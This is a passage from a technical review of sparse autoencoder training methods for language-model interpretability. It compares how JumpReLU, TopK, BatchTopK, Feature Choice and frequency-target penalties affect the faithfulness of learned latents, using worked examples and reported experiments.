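Coverage comes closer to measuring faithfulness than reconstruction error does, because it depends on when a latent fires. But a latent counts as on only above a cutoff chosen to give the best score, so coverage can miss weak false positives like those L1 leaves behind. Coverage also depends on which properties the researchers chose to list. The best dictionaries scored only 0.48 on the board-state properties in chess and 0.52 in Othello, compared with 0.98 and 0.99 for linear probes. Some latents detected configurations of several pieces, which aren't on the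 list, so low coverage doesn't necessarily mean that a latent is wrong.

### JumpReLU and the L0 penalty

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) penalizes the number of active latents directly. It replaces ReLU with JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold θ. Encoder values above θ pass through unchanged, and all others are set to zero. In the French example, a threshold of 0.7 sets the false reading of 0.6 to zero and leaves the true reading of 2 unchanged. Because the Gated encoder uses a shared direction w, it is mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder, so the two designs differ mainly in how they are trained.

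The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times L0. The difficulty is to learn θ. If θ moves from 0.500 to 0.501, then on almost any single token nothing changes, and the slope is zero. Over millions of tokens, though, a few have readings between 0.500 and 0.501. On those tokens the latent now falls silent, which changes the error and saves λ. The average loss therefore does have a slope:

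slope = (I − λ) · p(θ)

Here I is the average rise in error from silencing the latent on a token right at the threshold, and p(θ) is the density of readings there. Training raises θ when I is smaller than λ, because firing at the threshold then reduces the error by less than the penalty it adds, and lowers θ when I is larger.

Training estimates this slope using only the tokens whose readings fall inside a narrow window around θ. The estimates are noisy if the window is too narrow, because it contains few tokens, and biased if it is too wide. In software, this is done with a straight-through estimator, which treats the step as if it had a finite slope inside the window. In the original method, the penalty trains only the thresholds, while reconstruction error alone trains the encoder and decoder weights.

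For a single latent with a column of length one, silencing a feature of strength θ adds θ² to the error, so the threshold settles at √λ. The table compares this with L1 at the same threshold of 0.5.

| True strength | Best value under L1, λ = 1 | Best value under L0, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3 |

An L0 penalty still misses weak features. It removes the shrinkage, not the cutoff.

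The original JumpReLU experiments used activations from three sites in each of three layers of Gemma 2 9B, and dictionaries of about 131,000 latents. At the same L0, JumpReLU autoencoders preserved the language model's predictions better than Gated ones and at least as well as TopK. The main comparison didn't include a plain L1 autoencoder, so the case that JumpReLU beats L1 depends on earlier evidence from other models that Gated autoencoders beat L1. Raters found the latents of all three designs about equally interpretable. JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated ones did, but such latents never made up more than 0.06% of the dictionary.

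### Counting active latents by row or by column

Since average L0 equals the sum of the firing frequencies, the L0 penalty averaged over the data is

λ · (average L0) = λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

This is the L1 expression without the average values mⱼ, so the penalty now depends on how often latents fire, regardless of how strongly. It depends only on the sum of the frequencies, so one latent that fires on half of all tokens adds the same penalty as 500 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand. Replacing L1 with L0 therefore removes the distortion caused by activation strength, but the diagonal, full-column and full-row tables still receive the same penalty because L0 doesn't constrain how activations are distributed across rows or columns.

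A small change to the formula does make it a rule about rows. *Jumping Ahead* also tests a penalty on the squared gap between an input's L0 and a target T. Averaged over inputs, the squared gap is

(average L0 − T)² + variance of L0 across inputs

The first part sets the total, and the second penalizes any difference in L0 between inputs. With a target of 1, the penalty is 0 for the diagonal and full-column tables and 3 for the full-row table. The faithful French and cooking table has L0 values of 2, 1, 1 and 0, so its penalty is 0.5, even though real inputs can differ in how many features they contain. In a test on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the squared penalty brought L0 close to its targets, with about the same trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as the ordinary L0 penalty.

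In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) train JumpReLU autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models with a squared L0 penalty and a second penalty on latents that fire very often. The approximate gradient makes the second penalty easy to add, because averaging a latent's on-or-off state over a batch gives its firing frequency. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, this penalty prevented high-frequency latents from forming.

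### What later work kept

Several large projects use learned thresholds instead of the original L1 penalty. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains JumpReLU autoencoders on Qwen3 models with the plain L0 penalty. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) suggests that giving each latent its own threshold may help because each threshold can settle near the correct cutoff for its latent.

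At Anthropic, Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025, *Circuits Updates*) kept JumpReLU but changed the penalty on each latent to λ · tanh(4Lz), where L is again the length of the latent's decoder column. For a column of length one, the penalty is 0.38λ for a latent at 0.1 and almost exactly λ for any latent above 1, so it is close to a count of active latents but has a smooth slope. They use the approximate gradient to train all the weights, not only the thresholds. They also add a very small penalty on latents that stay inactive, which pushes them towards firing, as neither L1 nor L0 does. They report that this second penalty helped a great deal against dead latents, though they had not tested every part of the recipe separately.

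These recipes have more settings to tune than methods that fix the number of active latents. The post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* says most practitioners avoid JumpReLU because BatchTopK is much easier to train.

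## A fixed number of active latents: TopK and BatchTopK

An autoencoder can be made sparse without a penalty by keeping only the k largest latent activations for each input and setting the rest to zero. The number of active latents is then chosen directly, by setting k. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) introduced this rule for images. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to large language models in 2024 under the name TopK.

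### The k-sparse autoencoder

Makhzani and Frey contrasted their rule with lifetime-sparsity penalties, under which a single input can still activate many units at once. The k-sparse autoencoder rules that out. Each training input goes through four steps:

1. The encoder takes the dot product of the input with each latent's decoder column and adds an offset. This gives one reading per latent.
2. It keeps the k largest readings and sets the others to zero.
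3. The decoder reconstructs the input from the k values that remain.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of those k latents to reduce the squared error.

TopK training updates only the k most active latents on each input, so a latent that never reaches the top k stays dead. Makhzani and Frey describe this problem at low k, for instance k = 15 on handwritten digits. They address it by starting at k = 100 and lowering k over the first half of training.

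Keeping the largest readings doesn't always keep the right latents. The French example shows this if we add a football feature with direction (0, 1). A French match report with French at strength 2 and football at strength 1 has the activation (2, 1). The plain dot products are 2 for French, 2 for cooking and 1 for football, so with k = 2 the French and cooking latents fire and the football latent doesn't. We can't detect this mistake from the reconstruction error, because French and cooking at strength 1.25 each add up to exactly (2, 1).

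Makhzani and Frey prove that selection by size works if the directions overlap little enough. Let μ be the largest overlap between any two decoder columns of length one, measured by the size of their dot product. Let an input contain k features, with strengths from z₁ (the strongest) down to z_k. The k largest readings then belong to the right latents whenever

kμ ≤ z_k / (2z₁)

Overlap changes each reading by at most kμz₁, so a present feature has a reading of at least z_k − kμz₁, and an absent one has a reading of at most kμz₁. Under the condition, no absent feature can have a higher reading than a present one.

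The right-hand side is never more than ½, so the condition requires kμ to be at most ½. In the match report kμ is 1.6, so the condition fails. It also fails for large dictionaries. Activations in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, have 768 dimensions. Among any 32,768 directions in that space, at least one pair must overlap by about 0.036 or more (a standard result called the Welch bound), so the condition fails for every k above 14. Gao and colleagues' scaling experiments used k from 32 to 512. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that TopK will choose well in these cases, but the condition covers the worst case, and TopK may still choose well on typical inputs. Their encoder also has its own weights, which can correct for some of the overlap.

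### No penalty and no shrinkage

Gao and colleagues minimize squared reconstruction error plus a small auxiliary term to revive dead latents. Without an L1 penalty, the loss doesn't push the value of a kept latent below the feature's true strength. Fixing the length of the decoder columns also becomes optional, though Gao and colleagues still do it because it slightly improves reconstruction.

*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives the main encoders from the problem of finding non-negative values that best balance closeness to the readings against a sparsity penalty. If the penalty is proportional to the sum of the values, the solution subtracts a constant from every reading and sets negative results to zero, which is the L1 solution with its shrinkage. If the penalty is the same for every active latent, the solution is JumpReLU. If the penalty is zero for up to k active latents and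 infinite beyond that, the solution is TopK.

### The comparison with L1

Gao and colleagues compared TopK with three other designs on activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 small: an ordinary ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty, the Gated autoencoder, and ProLU, a thresholded design much like JumpReLU. They tuned the baselines a fair amount. For the L1 autoencoder, they tried five penalty strengths and four learning rates, and trained for eight epochs of 6.4 billion tokens.

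With 32,768 latents, TopK had a better trade-off between L0 and reconstruction error than the L1 and ProLU autoencoders, and about the same trade-off as the Gated one. At an L0 of 128, its advantage over L1 grew with dictionary size. With 131,072 latents, the language model predicted text better from TopK's reconstructions than from those of any other design, including Gated. Even at the same L0 and reconstruction error, TopK damaged the predictions less, so its errors seem to fall more on parts of the activation that the model uses less.

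Shrinkage explains only part of the gap between TopK and L1 autoencoders. In Gao and colleagues' shrinkage test, refitting the activation values improved the L1 autoencoders, but not enough to match TopK. Dead latents don't explain the rest, since the baselines had about as few as TopK, or fewer. As with the Gated autoencoder, the L1 penalty must also have affected which directions the dictionary contained or which latents fired.

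Gao and colleagues also ran two tests that come closer to measuring faithfulness. In the first, they looked for the single latent that best predicted each label in 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying a text's language. TopK generally did better than L1. In the second, they automatically described each latent by the short token patterns on which it fires. The descriptions covered over 1.5 times as large a share of a latent's firings for TopK as for L1, and their precision was at least 0.9 times as high. They take this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious firings, which is plausible because TopK removes most small values. However, the descriptions capture only very simple patterns, so a firing they miss could be spurious or could have a complicated cause.

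Gao and colleagues warn against reading too much into the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. With k = 1 and an unlimited number of latents, an autoencoder could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each one its own latent, but we would learn nothing about the network from its dictionary.

### The same k for every input

TopK is the purest population rule. Every row of the activity table has k marks, or very occasionally fewer if an input has fewer than k positive readings. The columns can have any firing frequencies that add up to k. With 32,768 latents and k = 32, the average latent fires on one token in 1,024. But the rule would also permit a dictionary in which the same 32 latents fire on every token and the other 32,736 are dead, and only the reconstruction error discourages this.

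Fixing the number of active latents per input causes problems when inputs differ in complexity. Suppose k = 3 and the dictionary has a correct latent for every feature. A simple input contains one feature, at strength 4, and a complex input contains five, at strengths 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The encoder computes all these strengths correctly, but on the simple input it also assigns 0.3 and 0.2 to two latents for absent features, because their directions overlap slightly with that of the present feature. All other directions are orthogonal. The last row of the table shows BatchTopK, which pools the budget of the two inputs.

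| | Simple input | Complex input |
|---|---|---|
| True readings | 4 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| False readings | 0.3, 0.2 | None |
| TopK with k = 3 keeps | 4, 0.3, 0.2 | 5, 4, 3 |
| BatchTopK with an average of 3 keeps | 4 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |

On the complex input, TopK drops two real features, leaving a squared error of 2² + 1² = 5. On the simple input, it adds two false positives, with a squared error of 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13. The first error is much larger, but both count against faithfulness. TopK drops a feature of strength 2 on one input and keeps a false activation of 0.2 on the other, so whether a latent fires depends on what else the input contains, when it should depend only on the latent's own feature.

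Some evidence suggests that real inputs vary in this way. Gao and colleagues found that tokens later in a text were harder to reconstruct, and suspect that these tokens' activations hold more features. Among the latents that fire most often in GPT-2 small, they found one that grows stronger towards the end of the context and another that grows stronger towards the beginning. Both seemed to stop abruptly at low values, and Gao and colleagues think TopK was probably cutting them off. They list the fixed k among the method's limitations and say that a limit on the average L0 would be better.

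Changing k after training doesn't help much. When Gao and colleagues let a trained TopK autoencoder use more latents than in training, the reconstruction improved slightly at first and then became substantially worse. A fixed threshold that let through more than k latents performed even worse. They reduced the problem by training on two reconstructions together, one with k latents and one with 4k, though this made results at k slightly worse.

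A likely cause is that an unselected latent receives no correction from the reconstruction error, so its reading can be almost anything below the cutoff. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) added an L1 penalty on those readings, but only for latents that some other input in the batch had selected. They tested it on three image-recognition models and two image datasets, with 8,192 latents and k at 32, 64 or 128. Reconstruction stayed about the same, and in every setting the images that activated a given latent became more alike. In one model at k = 32, the average share of a latent's images in its most common category rose from 24% to 38%. This score favors narrow latents, since a correct latent for "striped" would score low for firing on both zebras and deckchairs. But the result suggests that limiting how many latents each input activates is not enough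 to make latents selective.

### Pooling the budget over a batch

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) keeps the average of k active latents per input but drops the limit for each input. For a batch of n inputs, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest readings across the whole batch. In the example, it keeps six readings across the two inputs, and these are exactly the true ones.

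This is a problem after training, because whether a latent is active on one input would depend on the other inputs in its batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore record the smallest value that survives in each of a number of batches and average these into one threshold, θ. After training, a latent fires whenever its value is above θ, so the encoder becomes a JumpReLU encoder in which all latents share one threshold. According to *BatchTopK a simple improvement for TopK SAEs*, an earlier post on the method, the switch improved results slightly, probably because each batch's cutoff is a noisy estimate of the same threshold.

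A hard limit acts like a penalty whose strength adjusts until the limit holds. *Priors in Time* (2025) makes this exact. TopK sets a separate penalty strength for each input, while BatchTopK sets one for the whole batch. An L0 penalty of λ keeps latents with readings above √λ. In the example, reproducing TopK's choices would require λ below 0.04 on the simple input and between 4 and 9 on the complex one, at least a hundredfold difference. Any λ between 0.09 and 1 reproduces BatchTopK's choices on both.

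BatchTopK is thus closer to a self-tuning L0 penalty than to TopK. It fixes only the total number of activations across a batch, so it is no longer a strict population rule. In Bussmann and colleagues' experiments, a batch had 4,096 tokens, so k = 32 allowed 131,072 activations. Eleven tokens could in principle use all of them, since the dictionary had 12,288 latents. One latent could also fire on every token in the batch.

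Ayonrinde's Mutual Choice, developed at the same time, makes the same selection. Ayonrinde adds a second auxiliary term for latents that fire less often than expected. Mutual Choice also preserved GPT-2 small's predictions better than TopK at the same sparsity.

### Results on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B

Bussmann and colleagues trained all their autoencoders on a billion tokens of web text, with k at 16, 32 and 64. At a fixed L0 of 32, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and degraded the models' predictions less. On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK was better at most of the dictionary sizes they tried, which ranged from 3,072 to 24,576 latents. With 12,288 latents, it was better at all three values of k.

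BatchTopK's results against JumpReLU were more mixed. On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK did better on both measures at every sparsity level. On Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents, it had lower reconstruction error throughout, but it preserved the model's predictions better only at k = 16, while JumpReLU did so at k = 32 and k = 64. JumpReLU can give each latent its own threshold, which may help more in the larger model, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Matching the L0 of the two methods also required some searching for the right JumpReLU penalties. The penalties that gave an L0 near 16, 32 and 64 were 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, and 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B.

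With BatchTopK, the number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. Many of the lowest counts came from the marker at the start of every text. Its activation carries almost no information, but TopK would still have used 32 latents for it. *SAeUron* (2025) found a similar pattern in an image generator, where BatchTopK activated more latents for detailed patches of an image than for the background.

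These results concern reconstruction. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether people found the latents easier to interpret, but argued that they should be about as interpretable as TopK's because the designs are so similar. The variation in L0 is encouraging, but it doesn't show that each token received the right number of latents, since nobody knows how many features those tokens contain.

The method is still used. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, trains all its autoencoders with BatchTopK and then switches to a threshold.

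### Does size measure importance?

TopK and BatchTopK both assume that larger activations matter more, which Ayonrinde calls the monotonic importance heuristic. This assumption is exactly right for reconstruction if the decoder columns have length one and lie at right angles. Dropping a latent of value z then adds z² to the error, so it is always best to drop the smallest. The assumption can fail when the columns overlap, as in the French match report.

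BatchTopK can also fail without much overlap, because features may have different natural scales. If the weakest feature on the complex input in the earlier example had strength 0.25 instead of 1, BatchTopK would drop it and keep the false reading of 0.3 on the simple input. No shared threshold can keep the 0.25 and drop the 0.3. JumpReLU could, because it gives each latent its own threshold. Even the choice of latents that gives the best reconstruction may be wrong about the network, since a small activation can have a large effect on what the model does next. Ayonrinde acknowledges that current methods capture such activations poorly.

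Another problem with TopK is that it keeps only the largest positive readings, so it would keep a reading of 0.1 over one of −5. Zhu and colleagues instead keep the k readings furthest from zero, and give an example of a latent that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". They report better results than with TopK or JumpReLU across four language models and seven probing and steering tasks. Such a latent is more faithful only if the network represents the two words as opposite ends of one feature rather than as two features.

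*Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that BatchTopK creates an "activation lottery", in which rare but very large activations use up the budget and crowd out smaller, more informative ones. The paper's method scores every latent over the batch, selects a pool of the highest-scoring latents, and applies BatchTopK within that pool. On the small language model Pythia-160M, pools of three to five times k latents did better than plain BatchTopK at identifying a known concept from a few latents, but plain BatchTopK still had the best reconstruction.

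Oozeer and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than their result. One of the two scores that worked best was the square root of the sum of a latent's squared activations. They say this score favors a latent that activates at 10 on half of the inputs over one that activates at 100 on 5% of them. But the mean squares are 50 and 500, so it favors the rare, strong latent. The other score is the same sum without the square root, plus a constant, so it ranks latents in the same order. The improvement on Pythia therefore probably did not come from removing rare spikes. Oozeer and colleagues also built synthetic data with rare strong features and frequent weak ones, which could have tested the explanation directly. BatchTopK explained about 99% of the variance in that data, but their own method trained so poorly that they had not yet measured which features either method recovered.

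## Targets for how often each latent fires

Frequency targets set how often each latent should fire across inputs, but they don't limit how many latents can fire on a single input. Researchers used these targets on images years before they trained sparse autoencoders on language models.

### Penalties on average activity

Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2007), in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, added a target to a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network whose hidden units switch on or off at random with probabilities that depend on the input. Their penalty is

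λ Σⱼ (p − aⱼ)²

where aⱼ is the average probability that unit j is on, and p is the target. They set p to 0.02 in the first layer and 0.05 in the second.

The target changed what the network learned from patches of natural images. In the second layer, 17% of the units responded most strongly to two edges meeting at nearly a right angle. Only 2% did without the penalty, while 22% of neurons in the macaque's visual area V2 do. This shows that constraining how often each unit fires can affect which features emerge, although the comparison is with the brain rather than with a list of known features.

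Small batches cause a problem for this penalty. In a batch of n inputs, the expected squared gap is (p − a)² plus v/n, where v is the variance of the unit's value across inputs. The v/n term penalizes a unit for responding differently to different inputs, even though a useful unit should do so. Lee and colleagues reduced the problem by applying the penalty only to each unit's offset and training the weights only on the main objective.

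A later penalty for autoencoders uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a target ρ and an average output ρ̂, it is

KL(ρ‖ρ̂) = ρ log(ρ/ρ̂) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂))

This is zero when ρ̂ equals ρ. It grows without limit as ρ̂ approaches 0 or 1.

The KL penalty suits sigmoid units, whose outputs always lie between 0 and 1. A sigmoid is almost flat near 0, which makes a nearly silent unit hard to move, but the KL penalty steepens there enough to compensate. If a unit gives the same output ρ̂ on every input, raising its bias changes the KL penalty at a rate of ρ̂ − ρ, and the squared penalty (ρ̂ − ρ)² at a rate of 2(ρ̂ − ρ)ρ̂(1 − ρ̂). With a target ρ of 0.05 and an average output ρ̂ of 0.001, these rates are −0.049 and about −0.0001, so the KL penalty pushes the unit back towards firing about 500 times as hard.

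ReLU units have no upper limit, and Makhzani and Frey (2014) point out in *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* that their average activation can exceed 1, where the KL penalty requires the logarithm of a negative number. The average also doesn't determine how often a ReLU unit fires, because it depends on how strongly the unit fires too, as the L1 penalty does. If a ReLU latent is dead, small changes to its weights leave its output at zero, so the KL penalty's gradient can't revive it. Makhzani and Frey add that the KL penalty works only for some targets, and that a good value for its weight λ is often very hard to find.

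### Winner-take-all autoencoders

Makhzani and Frey replaced the penalty with a hard rule. For each hidden unit, their autoencoder keeps the largest k percent of its values across a batch and sets the others to zero. With 100 images and k = 5, every unit keeps its five largest values. The decoder reconstructs the images from the values that are kept, and the reconstruction error updates the encoder only through them. After training, they remove the rule and use the plain ReLU outputs.

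This method applies TopK across the batch for each latent, rather than across the latents for each example. It needs no sparsity coefficient λ, and every latent is updated on every batch, so Makhzani and Frey no longer had to lower k gradually during training, as they had for small k in their earlier k-sparse autoencoder.

Makhzani and Frey tested the features by training a linear classifier on them to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. With 2,000 units and a lifetime sparsity of 5%, the error was 1.20%, compared with 1.35% for the k-sparse autoencoder. The difference is 15 mistakes on 10,000 test images, which could easily be chance. They also attribute the better results partly to being able to train larger networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of lifetime sparsity. Classification error also doesn't measure faithfulness.

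Their more informative observation is that the firing rate changed what the units learned. When each unit could fire on many images, it learned small, local marks that were too primitive for good classification. At lower rates, the units learned longer pen strokes, and classification improved. When the rate was too low, the features became too global and no longer divided the digits into parts.

The same thing happened in a convolutional version, which slides each filter over the image and keeps only its strongest response. On MNIST, a rate of 20% gave useful features, but a rate of 5% gave filters that were too rare and too diverse to divide digits into parts, even though 5% had worked well with 2,000 units.

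The total number of active units probably explains the difference. At a rate of 5%, the network with 2,000 units uses an average of 100 per image, while the convolutional network, with 64 filters, uses about three. At 20%, the convolutional network uses about 13. A network that has to reconstruct a digit from three filters will tend to learn filters that look like whole digits, just as a tight limit on L0 favors a single latent for "French recipe" over one for French and one for cooking. In this design the average L0 rises with the rate, so Makhzani and Frey's finding could result from too few active units per image as much as from too much lifetime sparsity.

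### Feature Choice

Ayonrinde's Feature Choice applies nearly the same rule to language models. For each latent, it keeps the m tokens in a batch with the highest encoder readings. Some mixture-of-experts models similarly have each specialist subnetwork process a fixed number of tokens.

In the uniform version, every latent has the same m. Ayonrinde argues that if all features are about equally informative, equal frequencies make each firing as informative as possible. This is correct when the total firing rate is fixed. Two latents that each fire on 0.8% of tokens can carry up to 0.134 bits per token between them, while latents that fire on 0.1% and 1.5% can carry only 0.124. But this argument is about efficient coding, and a faithful latent has to fire as often as its feature occurs, even if other frequencies would carry more information.

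Ayonrinde's experiments used batches of 1,536 tokens, with 0.8% of token-latent pairs active. A uniform target therefore gives each latent about 12 firings per batch (1,536 × 0.008).

A feature that occurs on one token in 10,000 appears 0.15 times on average in such a batch, but its latent fires 12 times, about 80 times as often as it should. About 86% of batches don't contain the feature, so all 12 firings in each of those batches are false.

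A feature present on 30% of tokens has the opposite problem. It appears on about 461 tokens in a batch, but a single latent can cover only 2.7% of them, so covering them all takes about 38 latents. The rule forces feature splitting regardless of the data. Only features with a true frequency near 0.8% can have a faithful latent, and even their counts vary by chance, typically between about 9 and 16 per batch.

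The harm from false firings depends on their values. Ayonrinde's selection rule always picks m tokens for each latent, although the paper describes the limit as "at most m tokens". The rule multiplies the readings by a mask of ones and zeros, and the paper specifies no ReLU or minimum value for the readings it keeps. Taken literally, with m = 12, a latent with only three good matches in a batch would also fire on nine bad ones. If some of those readings were negative, the decoder would subtract the latent's direction from the reconstruction. Training can push the false readings close to zero, which makes them harmless for reconstruction, but the latent still counts as active. The winner-take-all autoencoder avoids part of this problem because it applies ReLU before selecting, so a bad match can stay at zero.

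### The Zipf version

To allow for common and rare features, Ayonrinde gives each latent its own quota:

mᵢ ∝ 1/(i + β)^α

Here i is the latent's rank when all latents are sorted by firing frequency. The formula is a form of Zipf's law, which also describes how often words occur in a language. Ayonrinde fitted it to the firing frequencies of Gao and colleagues' published TopK autoencoders. It explained 98.2% of the variance over all latents and 99.6% between ranks 100 and 20,000. For GPT-2 small, the best-fitting values were α ≈ 1 and β ≈ 6.8.

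The table applies the formula to a dictionary of 6,144 latents, with the same batch size and activity as before. The procedure rounds each quota down.

| Rank of the latent | Tokens per batch | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,436 | 93% |
| 20 | 418 | 27% |
| 100 | 104 | 6.8% |
| 1,000 | 11 | 0.7% |
| 6,144 | 1 | 0.07% |

A feature that occurs on 30% of tokens now fits a single latent at about rank 17. The rarest latents still fire on at least one token per batch, so a latent for a feature that occurs once in 10,000 tokens fires 6.5 times as often as it should, down from 80 times. Fixing this with whole-token quotas requires a larger batch. Ayonrinde says that batches should be large enough for each feature to turn up every few batches, but a feature that turns up in one batch out of seven needs a quota below one.

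Training has two phases, the second of which is optional. In the first, the autoencoder trains with Mutual Choice, which limits only the total number of firings in a batch, and an extra loss term trains "dying" latents to reconstruct the remaining error. A latent counts as dying if it is among the 25% that fire least often and fires less than 60% as often as the curve predicts. The second phase fine-tunes the autoencoder under the Feature Choice quotas without any extra loss terms.

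Ayonrinde trained on activations from layer 6 of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries 4 to 32 times as wide as the activation. Training lasted 10,000 steps (about 15 million tokens) or until convergence, whereas Bussmann and colleagues used a billion tokens in their BatchTopK experiments. The measure was "loss recovered", the share of the language model's predictive ability that the reconstructions preserve. Feature Choice did better than TopK at the same sparsity, with no dead latents. Within Feature Choice, Zipf quotas beat uniform ones by more than 10% on this measure.

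That is good evidence against uniform quotas, as the arithmetic suggests, but much weaker evidence that the Zipf quotas are right. Ayonrinde reports no comparison with other uneven distributions, or with quotas set to each latent's firing frequency at the end of the first phase. Also, loss recovered measures reconstruction rather than faithfulness.

A deeper problem is that the curve describes how often the latents of TopK autoencoders fire, and those latents may be unfaithful. If a latent for words beginning with S doesn't fire on "short", it fires less often than the feature occurs. If twenty latents split one common feature between them, the data contain twenty rare latents instead of one common one. Quotas based on these frequencies would reproduce the same errors in the next autoencoder.

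Ayonrinde's account of the curve adds to this doubt. The firing frequencies of an untrained autoencoder fit the curve only up to a rank of about 3,000, and those of a trained one up to about 24,000. Ayonrinde suggests that latents which happen to fire often at the start receive more corrections, become more useful, and so fire even more. If so, the curve partly reflects how autoencoders train and would look similar even if the network's features followed another distribution. He also suggests that features may follow Zipf's law for the same reason words do. The curve would then reflect the language model, but nobody has separated this explanation from the first.

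The fit is worst among the rarest latents, beyond rank 20,000, where the real frequencies fall well below the curve. Ayonrinde interprets these latents as underused and trains them to fire more. But some features may be rarer than the curve predicts, in which case their latents should fire that rarely. Synthetic data with known feature frequencies could show which explanation is correct.

### Penalties on frequent latents

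A softer approach penalizes only latents that fire very often. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind added a term to the L0 penalty of JumpReLU autoencoders. Up to constants, the penalty becomes

λ Σⱼ (fⱼ + fⱼ²/f₀)

where fⱼ is a latent's firing frequency and f₀ sets the frequency at which the squared part takes over. With f₀ = 0.1, a latent that fires on half of all tokens adds 3λ to the loss, while 500 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand add only about 0.5λ together. The plain L0 penalty treats the two cases alike.

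The new term works by raising thresholds. For a latent at frequency f, the penalty for each additional firing is 1 + 2f/f₀ times the penalty under plain L0, which is 11 times as large for the latent that fires on half of all tokens. In the single-latent case, the threshold is the square root of this penalty, so it becomes about 3.3 times as high. If the latent represents a real and very common feature, it stops firing where that feature is weak.

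Smith and colleagues also considered penalizing only the squares of the firing frequencies. For a fixed average frequency, the sum of squares is smallest when all latents fire equally often, so this penalty would be a weaker version of the uniform target. They rejected it because it removes rare latents as well as frequent ones.

In dictionaries of about 131,000 latents trained on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the penalty largely eliminated the high-frequency latents and barely changed the rest of the frequency distribution. At the same L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU penalty, but still compared well with TopK and Gated autoencoders.

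The new penalty's effect on interpretability was less clear. A language model wrote a description of each latent and then used it to predict how strongly the latent would fire on new text. The scores for these predictions, averaged over latents, showed no clear pattern. Smith and colleagues preferred to weight each latent by how often it fires, because otherwise a dictionary could score well by having thousands of latents for specific word pairs, even if a few uninterpretable dense latents did most of the reconstruction. On the weighted score, the new penalty tended to beat standard JumpReLU, although Gated autoencoders seemed best at low L0.

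Smith and colleagues were unsure whether the penalty was an improvement, because it might only have divided each dense latent into several rarer ones that were just as hard to interpret. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of their work that covers the penalty, suggested that dense latents might together span a subspace that the model uses on most tokens. Dividing them would then move the dictionary further from the model's features, even if interpretability scores rose. Smith and colleagues agreed that this was plausible and called the penalty a proof of concept.

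Gemma Scope 2 nevertheless combines a version of this penalty with the squared L0 penalty, so its training penalizes both how often each latent fires and how many latents fire on each token. With an aggressive setting, McDougall and colleagues found no latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens. They also found that rarer latents were slightly easier to interpret. But if the language model has a feature present on 30% of tokens, these autoencoders can't contain a faithful latent for it, and would need at least three latents to cover it.

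### Ceilings and floors

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* describes Group Bias Adaptation, which sets a ceiling on how often each latent fires, along with a very low floor. It divides the latents into equal groups. The first group's target frequency might be 10%, and each later group has half the target of the one before. With ten groups, the last target would be about one token in 5,000.

Every 50 training steps, the method compares each latent's firing frequency with its target and adjusts only the offset, much as Lee and colleagues did:

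1. If the latent fires more often than its target, the method lowers its offset by a small fraction of its strongest recent reading.
2. If it fires on fewer than one token in a million, the method raises its offset by a small fraction of the average strongest reading in its group.
3. Otherwise, the offset stays the same.

A latent can fire at any frequency between the floor and its ceiling, which the paper calls a target. For example, a latent in the 10% group can represent a feature that occurs once in 10,000 tokens, and the method doesn't push it to fire more often. The method therefore needs no estimate of how common each feature is, only enough latents with high ceilings to represent the common ones. Because the offset has a lower limit, a few latents can exceed even the highest ceiling, and several did in the experiments.

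On the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, Group Bias Adaptation had about the same trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as TopK, and its latents were more consistent between training runs with different random starting points. Consistency is necessary for every run to recover the same true features, but not sufficient, because several runs can learn the same wrong features.

A rule can also set a minimum firing rate without a maximum. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) includes a version of BatchTopK called MinFire, which keeps each latent's strongest positive activation in every batch and then selects the remaining activations as usual. In a batch of 4,096 tokens, a latent for a feature that occurs once in 10,000 tokens would fire at least 2.4 times as often as the feature occurs, if it has a positive activation in every batch. Training switches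 to ordinary BatchTopK after the first 90%, so the latent can then stop firing on tokens where its feature is absent.

The experiments used synthetic data with 16,384 known features and the same number of latents. MinFire and similar changes to other methods substantially improved recovery of the true features, although BeFOND still did better, including on rare features. The methods had different target L0s, from 35 to 45 among the modified ones, so we can't tell from these results how much of the difference between them comes from the floor.

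## Latents that never fire and latents that almost always fire

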